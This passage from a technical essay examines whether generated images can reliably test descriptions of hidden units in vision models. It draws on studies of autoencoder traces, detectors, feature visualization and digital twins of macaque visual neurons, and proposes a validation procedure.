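The missing figure matters a great deal. For one class, let a be the average similarity among generated images, b the average among photographs, and c the average between the two sets. If CLIP's vectors all have length 1, then

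similarity of the two sets' average vectors = c / √(a · b)

Putting in a = 0.89 and c = 0.72 gives a different picture for each possible value of b:

| Similarity among photographs (b) | Similarity of the averages |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 |

In the first row, the generated images centre on the same point as the photographs but are less varied. In the last row, they also differ systematically from the photographs. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over 50 classes, but it shows that a similarity of 0.72 is compatible with either case.

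Less variety is enough to raise AUC. Suppose a unit's activations on the controls have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all activations follow normal distributions.

| Images of the concept | Mean | Standard deviation | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Generated, less varied | 2 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Generated, less varied and more typical | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 2.5 |

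The photographs include dogs that are half hidden, far away or badly lit, and these often activate the unit less than a control image does. A generator that produces only clear dogs leaves these out, so AUC rises from 0.81 to 0.96 even though the average activation is the same. MAD rises only if the generated dogs are also more typical.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of training data, gives an idea of how easy generated images can be to classify. The researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers on images from various generators and tested each classifier on new images from the same generator and on photographs.

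| Source of training images | Accuracy on new images from that source | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| SDXL | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| FLUX dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

A classifier trained on ImageNet photographs reached 73.0% on photographs. The paper's explanation is that classes are easier to tell apart in generated images. Unit tests use generated images on a network trained on photographs, which is easier than training on generated images and testing on photographs, so unit tests aren't necessarily off by as much as these gaps. The gaps do suggest that a unit could respond to nearly all generated images of dogs and still miss many photographs of dogs. Classifiers trained on images from the newer generators in the table did worse on photographs than those trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a generator that follows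 prompts better doesn't necessarily make the test more realistic.

### What can differ in an accurate picture

Framing directly affects units with a spatial map. Suppose a dog unit outputs 10 at every position the dog covers and 0 elsewhere. Its average-pooled activation is 6.1 if the dog fills 30 of the 49 positions, but 1.2 if the dog fills six. A prompt for a close-up can therefore make the unit look about five times as responsive as a prompt for a dog across a park would. Max pooling would give 10 in both cases.

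Photographs also contain clutter, such as furniture, people and signs, that a generated close-up often lacks. Some of these objects may suppress the unit, as the least activating patches did in Hesse and colleagues' work on VGG19, and others may activate it even when no dog is present. Style can also affect activation. If a generator tends to produce soft light, strong colours and a blurred background, a unit that responds to sharp edges may be less active on its images than on photographs, and one that responds to smooth surfaces may be more active.

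The last source of difference is harder to see. The decoder, the part of a generator that expands the compressed image into pixels, can leave a faint, regular pattern. This pattern shows up when software splits the image into spatial frequencies, which range from low (broad changes in brightness and colour) to high (fine detail). The diffusion process that creates the compressed image can also leave marks.

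An experimenter can vary the framing, clutter and style of a generated image by changing the prompt. Rewording the prompt won't remove the pattern that the decoder leaves in the image, but the experimenter can add the same pattern to a photograph and see whether the unit's activation changes.

### Passing photographs through the autoencoder

The decoder is half of an autoencoder, and the other half, the encoder, compresses an image. Running a photograph through the encoder and then the decoder produces a copy with the same dog, pose and background, but with the decoder's trace. Any difference in a unit's activation between the photograph and its copy comes from the autoencoder.

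Saugat Pandey used such copies in *Déjà-VAE* to analyze what makes generated images detectable. A generated image has already been through a decoder, so a second pass changes it very little, while a photograph changes more. Pandey measured how far the class token moved between each image and its copy at each layer of a vision transformer. The AUC below is the probability that the token moved less for a generated image than for a photograph, averaged over eight generators.

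| Vision model | Best intermediate layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| DINOv3 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

In all three models, the trace was much clearer in an intermediate layer than in the final one. CLIP showed the clearest trace, but this is partly misleading because at the same layer it also tended to rate blurred photographs as generated. The weaker trace in the final layer is mildly reassuring for work on descriptions, which concentrates on late layers, but some of the trace remains there. A small classifier that Pandey trained to recognise copies of photographs detected 98% of them from intermediate layers of DINOv3 and 50% from the final layer.

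The trace also depends on the exact decoder. For four versions of Stable Diffusion, copying with the generator's own autoencoder identified 94–100% of its images, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Copying with a nearly identical version of the autoencoder identified only 7–42%. The gap was largest for SDXL, at 100% with one release of its autoencoder and 7% with another. To imitate a generator's trace, a researcher therefore has to use the exact version of the autoencoder that the generator uses.

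Shrinking images, an ordinary step in preparing them, can weaken the trace. When Pandey shrank images to 256 by 256 pixels before copying them, the AUC for Midjourney's 1,024-pixel images fell from 0.99 to 0.73, while the AUC for Stable Diffusion's 512-pixel images fell by at most 0.03. Many classifiers take inputs of only 224 by 224 pixels, so little of the trace in a large generated image may reach their units.

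In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026) tested whether copying images with an autoencoder destroys information that a classifier needs. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on original medical images from four datasets and on copies from five autoencoders. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between originals and copies (p = 0.375). On photographs of skin lesions, balanced accuracy was 0.749 for the originals and 0.755 for copies from FLUX.2's autoencoder. But with one autoencoder that reproduced chest X-rays poorly, balanced accuracy fell from 0.263 to 0.205.

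So a good autoencoder preserves most of an image's content. But these classifiers were trained on the copies, so they could adapt to any trace the autoencoder left. An existing unit has fixed weights, so we can only learn how it responds to copies by measuring it.

### Regenerating the same photograph

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, added the diffusion model to this kind of test. Using two versions of Stable Diffusion, they compressed each of 1,000 photographs, ran the diffusion process backwards to turn the image partly into noise, then ran the process forwards again. If they went less than about halfway to pure noise, the result looked almost identical to the photograph.

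They then ran the results through a detector of generated images, a linear classifier on DINOv3 features. The further they had gone towards noise, the more confidently the detector classified the result as generated, even when the content had hardly changed. The autoencoder alone had much less effect. The detector classified 97.9% of untouched photographs as real, and 95.5% of those that had been through the autoencoder.

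To locate the cue, Cozzolino and colleagues combined the low frequencies of a photograph with the high frequencies of its regenerated version, and vice versa. The detector's classification mostly matched the image that supplied the low frequencies. The cue therefore lies mainly in broad variations across the picture, which shrinking and compression leave largely intact. The test included only photographs whose regenerated versions the detector already classified as generated, so it doesn't show how common the cue is.

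Regeneration also made the set of pictures less varied. The variance of the compressed images fell as the researchers took the photographs further towards noise. A diffusion model can thus reduce variety even when it starts from varied photographs, which adds to the effect of close-up prompts.

*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) provides further evidence that the decoder is not the only source of marks. A ResNet-50 learned to identify which generator made an image. Its accuracy hardly changed when the training and test images all went through an autoencoder first, or when the researchers cut the images into large patches and shuffled them. Identifying the generator therefore seems to require neither the original decoder's trace nor the overall layout.

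### From a detectable difference to a single unit

A detector can separate two sets of images almost perfectly even if each unit responds to them in nearly the same way. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent units, and generated images raise each unit's activation by a tenth of a standard deviation. For any one unit, a generated image would beat a matched photograph 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A detector that adds up all 1,000 activations gets a difference of

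0.1 · √1,000 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations

and an AUC of 0.99. The average AUC of Cozzolino and colleagues' best detector without fine-tuning was also about 0.99, over ten generators. Real units are correlated, so the calculation doesn't describe DINOv3. It does show that a detector's success can't tell a researcher how much a particular dog unit is affected. The shift could be spread thinly over the layer or concentrated in a few units.

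*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about hidden units. The researchers look for "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in separately trained networks. For every unit in one network, they find the unit in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own across positions and images. They keep a pair only if each unit is the other's best match.

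They compared OpenCLIP and DINOv2 in this way, once with photographs and once with diffusion-generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set produced about 93% as many pairs as the photographs did. The overlap between the two lists, measured as the number of shared pairs divided by the number on either list, was about 0.8. If there are 100 pairs from photographs and 93 from generated images, an overlap of 0.8 means about 86 shared pairs:

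shared pairs = 0.8 · (100 + 93) / 1.8 ≈ 86

About six in seven of the matches found with photographs therefore also held for generated images. This is good evidence that many hidden units keep much of their pattern of responses. But Rosetta neurons are a minority and tend to be more selective than other units, so they may also be more stable. The method also compares two networks on the same images, and correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of activation, so a pair would still match if generated images of dogs doubled the activation of both units.

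### Lessons from feature visualization

Researchers have long disputed whether the synthetic images produced by feature visualization explain a unit's response to photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much these optimised images help people predict a channel's response. Each participant saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either optimised images or photographs that strongly activated or suppressed the channel.

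Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimised images (guessing would give 50%). With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% and 65%. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than other people. The optimised images therefore helped, but less than photographs from the dataset.

This experiment measured what people can learn from an image, so the result could partly reflect how hard optimised images are to interpret. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the network instead. They made an optimised image for each output unit of InceptionV1, ran it through the network and compared each layer's activations with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 0 was the average for photographs of different classes and 1 the average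 for photographs of the same class.

The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, an optimised cat image had no more in common with a photographed cat than a photographed aeroplane did. The output unit responded to both kinds of cat image, but mostly through different units in the earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a network in which units' responses to photographs were unrelated to their responses to optimised images. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image and switches between two existing units. The combined unit responds to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image for it produces a doughnut. Doing this throughout the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

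These findings don't all apply to diffusion images. An image generated from the prompt "a dog" comes from a model trained on captioned pictures, and nobody adjusted it to activate the unit. The low scores in early layers come from extreme images that a search pushed far from anything in a dataset, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary generated dog. The matching results of Dravid and colleagues suggest that diffusion images are much closer to photographs. The findings are more relevant to the abstract patterns that DiffExplainer sometimes produces. LINE is an intermediate case, because it selects among descriptions but doesn't adjust the individual images.

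The switching circuit needs only a reliable way to tell generated images from photographs. Detectors such as that of Cozzolino and colleagues come close to providing one for diffusion images, so someone could build a unit that responds to dogs in generated images and to cats in photographs. Ordinary training does not obviously favor such a switch, so it is possible but not likely that a network would develop one. Because it is possible, generated images cannot prove how a unit treats photographs, however many are tested, without separate evidence that the unit treats the two alike.

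Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the inputs with the highest and lowest activations are not enough to predict a unit's other activations, even approximately, without a lot of prior knowledge about the unit. A CoSy-style test avoids the worst of this problem because it measures the unit on many images that were not selected by a search. The layer-by-layer comparison is easy to reuse for such images. Geirhos and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient check, so a low score is a reason for concern, but a high score doesn't establish that units treat the images like photographs.

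### Equal averages from different features

Suppose a unit adds 5 to its activation when an image shows grass and 2.5 when it shows fur in sharp detail. It doesn't respond to anything else about a dog. The researcher tests the description "dog" on photographs and on generated close-ups:

| | Photographs of dogs | Generated dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images with grass | 40% | 10% |
| Images with sharp fur | 40% | 100% |
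| Average contribution of grass | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average contribution of fur | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Average activation | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The unit's average activation is the same on both sets, but different features produce it. Grass accounts for two-thirds of the activation on the photographs, while fur accounts for five-sixths of it on the generated images. A researcher who studied only the generated images might change the description to "fur" and miss the main reason photographs of dogs activate the unit.

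Editing the images can reveal the difference. Compared with a sham edit, removing the grass from every image would lower the average activation by 2.0 for the photographs and by 0.5 for the generated images. Comparing individual images would also help, because the photographs with the highest activations would mostly show grass.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a similar problem with concept probes, which are classifiers that read a concept from a layer's activations. The researchers trained a probe for "horse", collected images that it wrongly classified as horses, and built a second probe from these false positives. The two probes had similar accuracy on the same held-out images, although the second came from pictures without horses. Accuracy alone could not show which features a probe relied on, and the same is true of a unit's average activation.

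### A validation procedure

A researcher testing the description "short dense coat" for a hidden unit in ResNet-50, for example, can find out how far to trust generated images by first using them on concepts with plenty of photographs.

1. Choose about 50 concepts with labelled photographs. Include ones related to the description, such as dog breeds with different coats, wolves and rugs.
2. Split the photographs of each concept into two halves.
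3. Generate an equal number of images of each concept, using the same generator, prompt template and settings as in the planned test.
4. Give all the images the same shape, size and file format.
5. Average the unit's activation over the images of each concept, separately for photographs and generated images, and compare the two rankings of the concepts.
6. Repeat the comparison for other units and layers.
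7. Find photographs that fit "short dense coat" and measure the unit on them.

#### Matching the files

Differences between the image files can easily skew the comparison in step 4. In the GenImage dataset, the photographs are JPEGs of various shapes, and the generated images are square PNGs. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) reports that squeezing the photographs into squares visibly distorted them. That study uses the same resampling method for both sets and stores every image as a PNG. Storing a photograph as a PNG doesn't undo its earlier JPEG compression, so Pandey saves both sets as JPEGs at the same quality.

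Pandey found an even simpler way to tell generated images from photographs in Chameleon, a collection of images from the web. Every photograph is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is.

The method used to match image sizes can also change the conclusion. A researcher can shrink a large photograph, which keeps the whole scene but makes it look sharper, or crop it, which keeps the original pixels but shows less of the scene. On one benchmark, Pandey's detector was 4.4 percentage points ahead of a rival when the photographs were shrunk and 9.7 points behind when they were cropped. It is therefore safer to test a unit both ways.

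#### Comparing the rankings

Here are invented averages for one unit and five concepts:

| Concept | Photographs | Generated images | Rank, photographs | Rank, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cat | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Lawn | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Sofa | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings. It would not change if generated images raised activation equally for every concept, so the average levels need a separate comparison. The correlation also doesn't show which concepts changed rank. In this example, generated cats activate the unit more than generated wolves do, so generated near misses would be misleading about what the unit confuses with a dog.

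Five concepts are far too few for a real test. With 50, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.88. The correlation between the rankings from the two halves of the photographs shows how much agreement to expect. If it is only 0.85, a correlation of 0.8 between photographs and generated images is close to the best possible. If it is nearly 1, 0.8 is a sign of a real difference.

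#### Checking each layer

A good result in one layer is weak evidence about another, because Pandey's traces were strongest in intermediate layers and Geirhos and colleagues found the largest differences in early ones. For a whole layer, the researcher can use the scale of Geirhos and colleagues:

scaled similarity = (g − d) / (s − d)

The scaled similarity is (g − d)/(s − d), where g is the average similarity between a layer's activations for a generated image and a photograph of the same concept, s is the average for two photographs of the same concept, and d is the average for photographs of different concepts. If g is 0.5, s is 0.6 and d is 0.2, the scaled similarity is 0.75. Because generated images tend to be typical, the scaled similarity could exceed 1, so a value near 1 doesn't show that they are as varied as photographs.

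*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) computes a direction for a concept in a hidden layer, once from photographs and once from generated images, and measures how well the two directions align. It also examines how editing the concept out of an image affects each set of explanations. This design suits learned feature directions particularly well.

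#### Finding the cause of a difference

If the unit responds differently to the two sets, the methods of Pandey and of Cozzolino and colleagues can narrow down the reason. The researcher measures the unit on four versions of each concept:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | Nothing |
| Copy from the generator's autoencoder | Decoder trace and small losses of detail |
| Photograph regenerated from partway to noise | Marks of the diffusion model |
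| Newly generated image | New composition, style and background |

If the activation changes for the autoencoder copy, the decoder is probably the cause, and a different generator may avoid the problem. If the activation changes only in the last row, the cause is probably the visible content, and more varied prompts may help. For example, the researcher could ask for small dogs at the edge of the frame in cluttered rooms.

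#### Photographs of the tested description

Good agreement on 50 known concepts makes the test of "short dense coat" more likely to be sound, but a generator may handle that phrase worse than class names, so the researcher also needs photographs that fit the description. An image-text model such as SigLIP can rank a large collection by how well each photograph fits the phrase. People who haven't seen the activations can then mark which of the top-ranked photographs show a short dense coat.

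The candidates should come from a wide range of SigLIP's scores. The highest-scoring photographs are likely to be clear, typical examples, so using only those would bring back the problem the photographs were supposed to solve. The researcher then calculates AUC for the chosen photographs and for the generated images, using the same controls for both.

| Generated images | Photographs | Most likely explanation |
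|---|---|---|
| High AUC | High AUC | Both kinds of image that fit the description activate the unit |
| High AUC | Low AUC | The unit responds to something the generator added, or only to very typical examples |
| Low AUC | High AUC | The generated images are a poor test of this description |
| Low AUC | Low AUC | The description is wrong, or too broad |

When generated images and photographs give different results, the photographs should count for more in a claim about photographs. They may still mislead if most of them share a background, so the researcher should edit the background in some of them or look for photographs with other backgrounds. If the collection contains only a few suitable photographs, the best substitute is to test closely related concepts, such as other kinds of coat. The researcher should then state that the evidence for the description itself comes mainly from generated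 images.

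## Descriptions tested on biological visual neurons

Neuroscientists have argued about artificial images and photographs for much longer than interpretability researchers have, because real neurons pose the same problem. A neuron in the visual cortex fires brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate, in spikes per second, corresponds to a unit's activation. Most of the experiments below used macaque monkeys and recorded from three areas. V1 is the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and its neurons respond mainly to edges at particular angles. Neurons in V4, a later stage, respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. Many neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which comes after V4, respond to complex things such as faces.

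### The 2005 debate

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays. Rust and Movshon (*In praise of artifice*) argued that experimenters should use artificial images, such as bars and gratings, to build models of neurons, and natural images only to test those models. Felsen and Dan (*A natural approach to studying vision*) argued that natural images are vital for understanding even the early stages of vision, because simple stimuli may not show how neurons handle what an animal sees in nature.

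Rust and Movshon's best argument is that features occur together in photographs, as dogs and lawns do, so a neuron that seems to respond to one may really be responding to the other. An experimenter can try to remove these correlations statistically, but this requires assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment was meant to discover.

Early models of V1 neurons passed the image through one or two filters. Researchers later added several mechanisms, including adjustment to contrast and suppression by whatever surrounds the neuron's preferred region. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers discovered all of these mechanisms with artificial stimuli. So when a simple filter model fails on natural scenes, it may be missing mechanisms that are already known.

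The best evidence for the other side comes from an experiment on anaesthetised cats in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005). The researchers first identified the pattern of light and dark that each neuron preferred. They then matched each natural image with a random one that had the same overall contrast and contained the preferred pattern at the same strength. If the pattern alone determined the response, the neuron should have been equally sensitive to it in both sets.

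This was true for "simple" cells, which respond to a pattern only at an exact position. "Complex" cells, which tolerate small shifts, were markedly more sensitive to the same pattern in natural images than in random ones. Further comparisons showed that the effect came from phase, the way an image's component waves line up to form edges and other structure, rather than from the strength of those waves. A model built only from responses to random images would therefore underestimate how strongly complex cells respond to natural scenes.

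This result supports Felsen and Dan's claim that natural images can reveal something simple stimuli miss. But to isolate the cause, the researchers had to make artificial images with only some of the properties of natural ones, the method Rust and Movshon recommend for settling such questions.

The two sides also disagree less about later visual areas. Rust and Movshon accept that natural images may be the best, or even the only, way to begin studying neurons with complex and unknown properties. Units in the late layers of a vision model pose a similar problem. Rust and Movshon still expect researchers to switch to artificial stimuli once they have a hypothesis to test, and to use natural images as the final benchmark.

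Among more recent papers, *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* warns that large collections of natural images can misrepresent basic visual phenomena, and uses artificial stimuli to correct a model. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* uses "motion clouds", which contain a natural-looking mixture of orientations but which the experimenter can still control numerically.

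### Evolving images for a neuron

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, let a neuron's own responses direct the search for images. Their generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. For most of their experiments, they recorded from IT cortex in six monkeys and followed these steps:

1. Start with 40 random grey textures.
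2. Show each image for a tenth of a second and count the neuron's spikes.
3. Keep the ten best lists of numbers, and make 30 new ones by mixing and slightly altering the more successful lists.
4. Repeat for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

This method resembles feature visualization but needs no gradients, so it works on a living neuron. In 45 of 46 experiments, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the generations. The average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals, while responses to a fixed set of reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly.

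Ponce and colleagues also compared the strongest response to any evolved image with the strongest response to any reference image. The difference was significant in 25 of 46 experiments, and in 24 of those the evolved image produced the stronger response. In the remaining experiment, the recording site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown.

The evolved images may have produced stronger responses than the reference images partly by luck, because the search tried far more of them. For one neuron, the researchers reduced this problem by showing the best image of each generation again two days later, with 10 to 12 repeats, alongside 2,550 natural images. Images from the later generations still produced very strong responses. The evolved image showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots, and half of the ten photographs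 that produced the neuron's strongest responses showed the head and torso of a monkey.

The most useful result for testing descriptions is that the evolved images, despite looking unnatural, helped predict the neuron's responses to photographs. After an evolution, the researchers used a layer of AlexNet to measure how similar the evolved image was to each photograph in a large collection. They showed the monkey the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and ten of the least similar. The most similar photographs produced the strongest responses of the three groups, though weaker ones than the evolved images did.

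As a further check, the researchers ran six experiments in V1, where they could measure each site's preferred orientation separately with gratings. The orientations in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with those preferences, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

None of this produces a description. Someone looking at the brown object might write "monkey", "face" or "dark spots on pink", and would need new images to choose among these descriptions.

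### Using a model to design the images

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo published a related experiment in *Science* on the day that study appeared, Williams reported in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*. They used an artificial neural network to model the monkey's visual system, synthesized images that the model predicted would drive chosen neurons, and showed them to the animals. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes the argument that such a model is already useful whether or not anyone understands how it works. Controlling neurons this way is good evidence that the model's predictions are accurate, but it doesn't establish what feature a neuron responds to.

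A network model can test far more images than an animal can view, but how well the resulting images drive a neuron depends on how accurately the model predicts the neuron's responses. Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images drove neurons better than images optimised on network models did.

Researchers now often use a digital twin, a model fitted to recordings that predicts how each recorded neuron would respond to any image. Testing images on the model is faster than showing them to an animal. At a fifth of a second per image, showing 1.2 million photographs to a monkey once each would take 67 hours without a break, and each photograph would have to be shown several times because neural responses are noisy.

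### From photographs to descriptions and back

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used digital twins to write and test descriptions of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. Their procedure closely resembles the tests used on artificial units:

1. Fit the twins to recordings from macaques viewing natural images.
2. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins, and find the 15 that each neuron should respond to most and the 15 it should respond to least.
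3. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that reads images and text, write a long, detailed caption for each photograph.
4. Give Gemini the captions and have it write one description of what excites the neuron and another of what suppresses it.
5. Have Gemini turn each description into 15 varied prompts, and generate an image from each with Imagen 4.0.
6. Rotate, shift and slightly resize each image to find the version with the strongest (or weakest) predicted response.
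7. Compare that response with the twin's responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

The researchers wrote suppressive descriptions only for neurons with enough background activity to suppress, 343 in V1 and 166 in V4.

Gemini works from captions in step 4 because such models are poor at comparing many images at once. To check the captions, the researchers generated a picture from each one. The pictures were much more similar to their original photographs than to unrelated ones. Gemini still can't describe a detail that the captions omit.

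The instructions call for visual features instead of object names, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" rather than "a tool". This matters because the images that most strongly activate a neuron may have no object in common. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. One of Lad and colleagues' descriptions in V4 was of a round, glossy, eye-like shape. In V1, the descriptions mostly named edges, fineness of detail and contrast, as decades of earlier experiments would predict.

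The table shows the share of neurons for which the images reached each threshold. The last column is for randomly chosen photographs that went through the same search over rotation, position and size.

| Neurons and type of description | Threshold | Generated images | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
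| V4, suppressive | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressive | Below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, exciting | Above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressive | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppressive | Below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The suppressive descriptions worked much less well in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, too many for one description to cover. They also suggest that language and image generators may handle exact orientations and fine detail poorly.

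### How hard the test was

The 95th percentile is fairly easy to reach, because 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs produce responses above it. As Lad and colleagues acknowledge, an image can pass while producing a much weaker response than the 15 photographs on which the description was based.

The random baseline is also puzzling. According to the paper, a neuron passes if its best generated image does, and each description yields 15 images. But the best of 15 random photographs would exceed the 95th percentile in

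1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

of cases, and the 99th in 14%, even without the search. The reported baselines are far lower, so they can't refer to the best of 15. Perhaps both columns really summarise all the images, in which case the comparison is fair. If only the baseline does, 54% and 14% are better figures for comparison. The exciting descriptions would still win easily, but the 56.6% for suppression in V1 would be no better than chance at that threshold.

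The search over rotations makes the orientation in each description untestable. It covers the full circle, so images generated from "horizontal edge" and "vertical edge" could score equally well on the same neuron. The researchers included the search because an image generator can't reliably draw an edge at a neuron's preferred angle. A program that draws edges could test orientation directly.

A harder baseline would use images generated from other neurons' descriptions. Random photographs differ from the test images in style and composition as well as content, so they don't control for a general effect of generated images. Swapping descriptions would control for that effect and show whether each description fits its own neuron better than it fits others.

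Lad and colleagues also measured how similar the neurons were to one another, using the population's predicted responses first to each neuron's most activating photographs and then to the images generated for each neuron. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. The descriptions therefore preserve some of the differences between neurons, particularly in V4, but lose much of the detail.

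Like other sufficiency tests, this one can pass a description that is too narrow, such as "eye" for a neuron that responds to all dark, round objects.

### What the digital twin leaves untested

No monkey saw the generated images. Every percentage in the table is based on the digital twins' predictions, as was the choice of original photographs. The study therefore shows that language can describe much of what the twins respond to. How well those descriptions apply to the neurons depends on how accurate the twins are.

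Each simulated V4 neuron is a weighted combination of features from one layer of a ResNet-50. It is the same kind of object as a learned feature direction, except that its weights come from neural recordings. A generated image could activate the simulated neuron through a feature that the real neuron does not respond to.

The researchers kept only neurons for which the twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average measured response to new test images. That left 84% of the recorded V1 neurons and 52% of the recorded V4 neurons. The success rates don't cover the excluded neurons, which may be harder to describe as well as harder to predict.

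Suppose predicted and real responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. If the twin predicts a response z standard deviations above the mean, the expected real response is r · z standard deviations above its own mean.

| Correlation | Real response when the twin predicts the 95th percentile | Real response when the twin predicts the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74th percentile | 82nd percentile |
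| 0.6 | 84th percentile | 92nd percentile |
| 0.8 | 91st percentile | 97th percentile |

For a neuron near the cut-off, many images that pass the test would be only moderately effective in the animal. Noise in the recordings makes a twin look less accurate than it is, so the table's estimates are too pessimistic in this respect. But they also rely on the optimistic assumption that the twin predicts responses to generated images as accurately as responses to natural ones.

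The models in the procedure may also share blind spots. Lad and colleagues point out that the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin's ResNet-50 overlap heavily with ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs. Features common in ImageNet may be easy to caption and draw, and well represented in the twin, whether or not they matter to the neuron. The random photographs also come from ImageNet, so the overlap can't explain the whole gap, but the results may not extend to other kinds of image.

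Lad and colleagues call direct experiments an essential next step. In support of their twins, they cite earlier work in which researchers used similar models to design images and then showed those images to animals. The main V4 study of this type, *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, included 55 neurons in this analysis and tested images optimised to excite each one. It therefore supports the use of twins in general but not any particular description.

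A stricter check would also test weaker responses. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, warns that a model can predict responses almost perfectly while relying on features that merely accompany the ones driving the neuron. Wang uses the model to alter images so that a neuron should fire at several specified levels, then measures whether it does. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes another approach, in which researchers built a V4 model by alternating between recording from neurons and retraining the model to correct it.

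### Sentences from groups of neurons

Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Can neurons speak?*, also connect neurons to language, but they don't test descriptions with generated images. Their system converts spikes from a mouse's visual cortex into an image representation that a language model can read. The language model then writes a sentence describing what the mouse is seeing, rather than what makes a particular neuron fire.

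The system needed about 30 neurons from V1, or 50 to 100 from later visual areas, for its sentences to match the scene better than a random caption did. With fewer neurons it still produced fluent sentences, so fluency is not evidence that a description reflects neural activity.

The study also shows that the choice of baseline affects how good a similarity score looks. When the researchers trained the system on only the first 200 frames of a film, its sentences for the remaining frames had an average similarity of 0.170 to the reference captions, well above 0.062 for random text. But elsewhere in the study, a random caption scored about 0.28. In a fairer test on new photographs, the sentences scored 0.282 against the right caption and 0.222 against captions of other photographs, a small but significant difference.

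### What carries over to artificial units

Rust and Movshon's argument about correlations applies fully to artificial units, because it depends on the photographs and not on what responds to them. Their advice to return to natural images for the final check also applies. Lad and colleagues' procedure stops before that check, although it takes little compute for an artificial unit.

The result for complex cells is also a reason to be careful with tests on plain backgrounds, because units in networks trained on photographs could have similar context effects.

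Ponce and colleagues similarly found that when they changed the position, size and rotation of their images, a neuron's ranking of natural images stayed more consistent than its ranking of evolved images. If the same is true of a network unit, testing it only with the synthetic images that activate it most could make it look less tolerant of such changes than it is on ordinary photographs.

Other difficulties are specific to biological neurons, whose responses to the same image vary between showings and can weaken over a session. Experimenters therefore need repeated measurements and reference images. A unit in an ordinary vision model has no such noise, and researchers can run it on every photograph in a dataset, so they do not need a digital twin or any correction based on the twin's accuracy.

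Rust and Movshon's worry about missing mechanisms also applies differently to artificial units. When a model of a biological neuron fails on natural scenes, a neuroscientist may not know which part of the neuron's circuitry the model lacks. But an artificial network is itself a complete and exact model of each unit's response. If a prediction from the description "dog" is wrong, either the description is wrong or incomplete, or someone has misjudged whether the image fits it.
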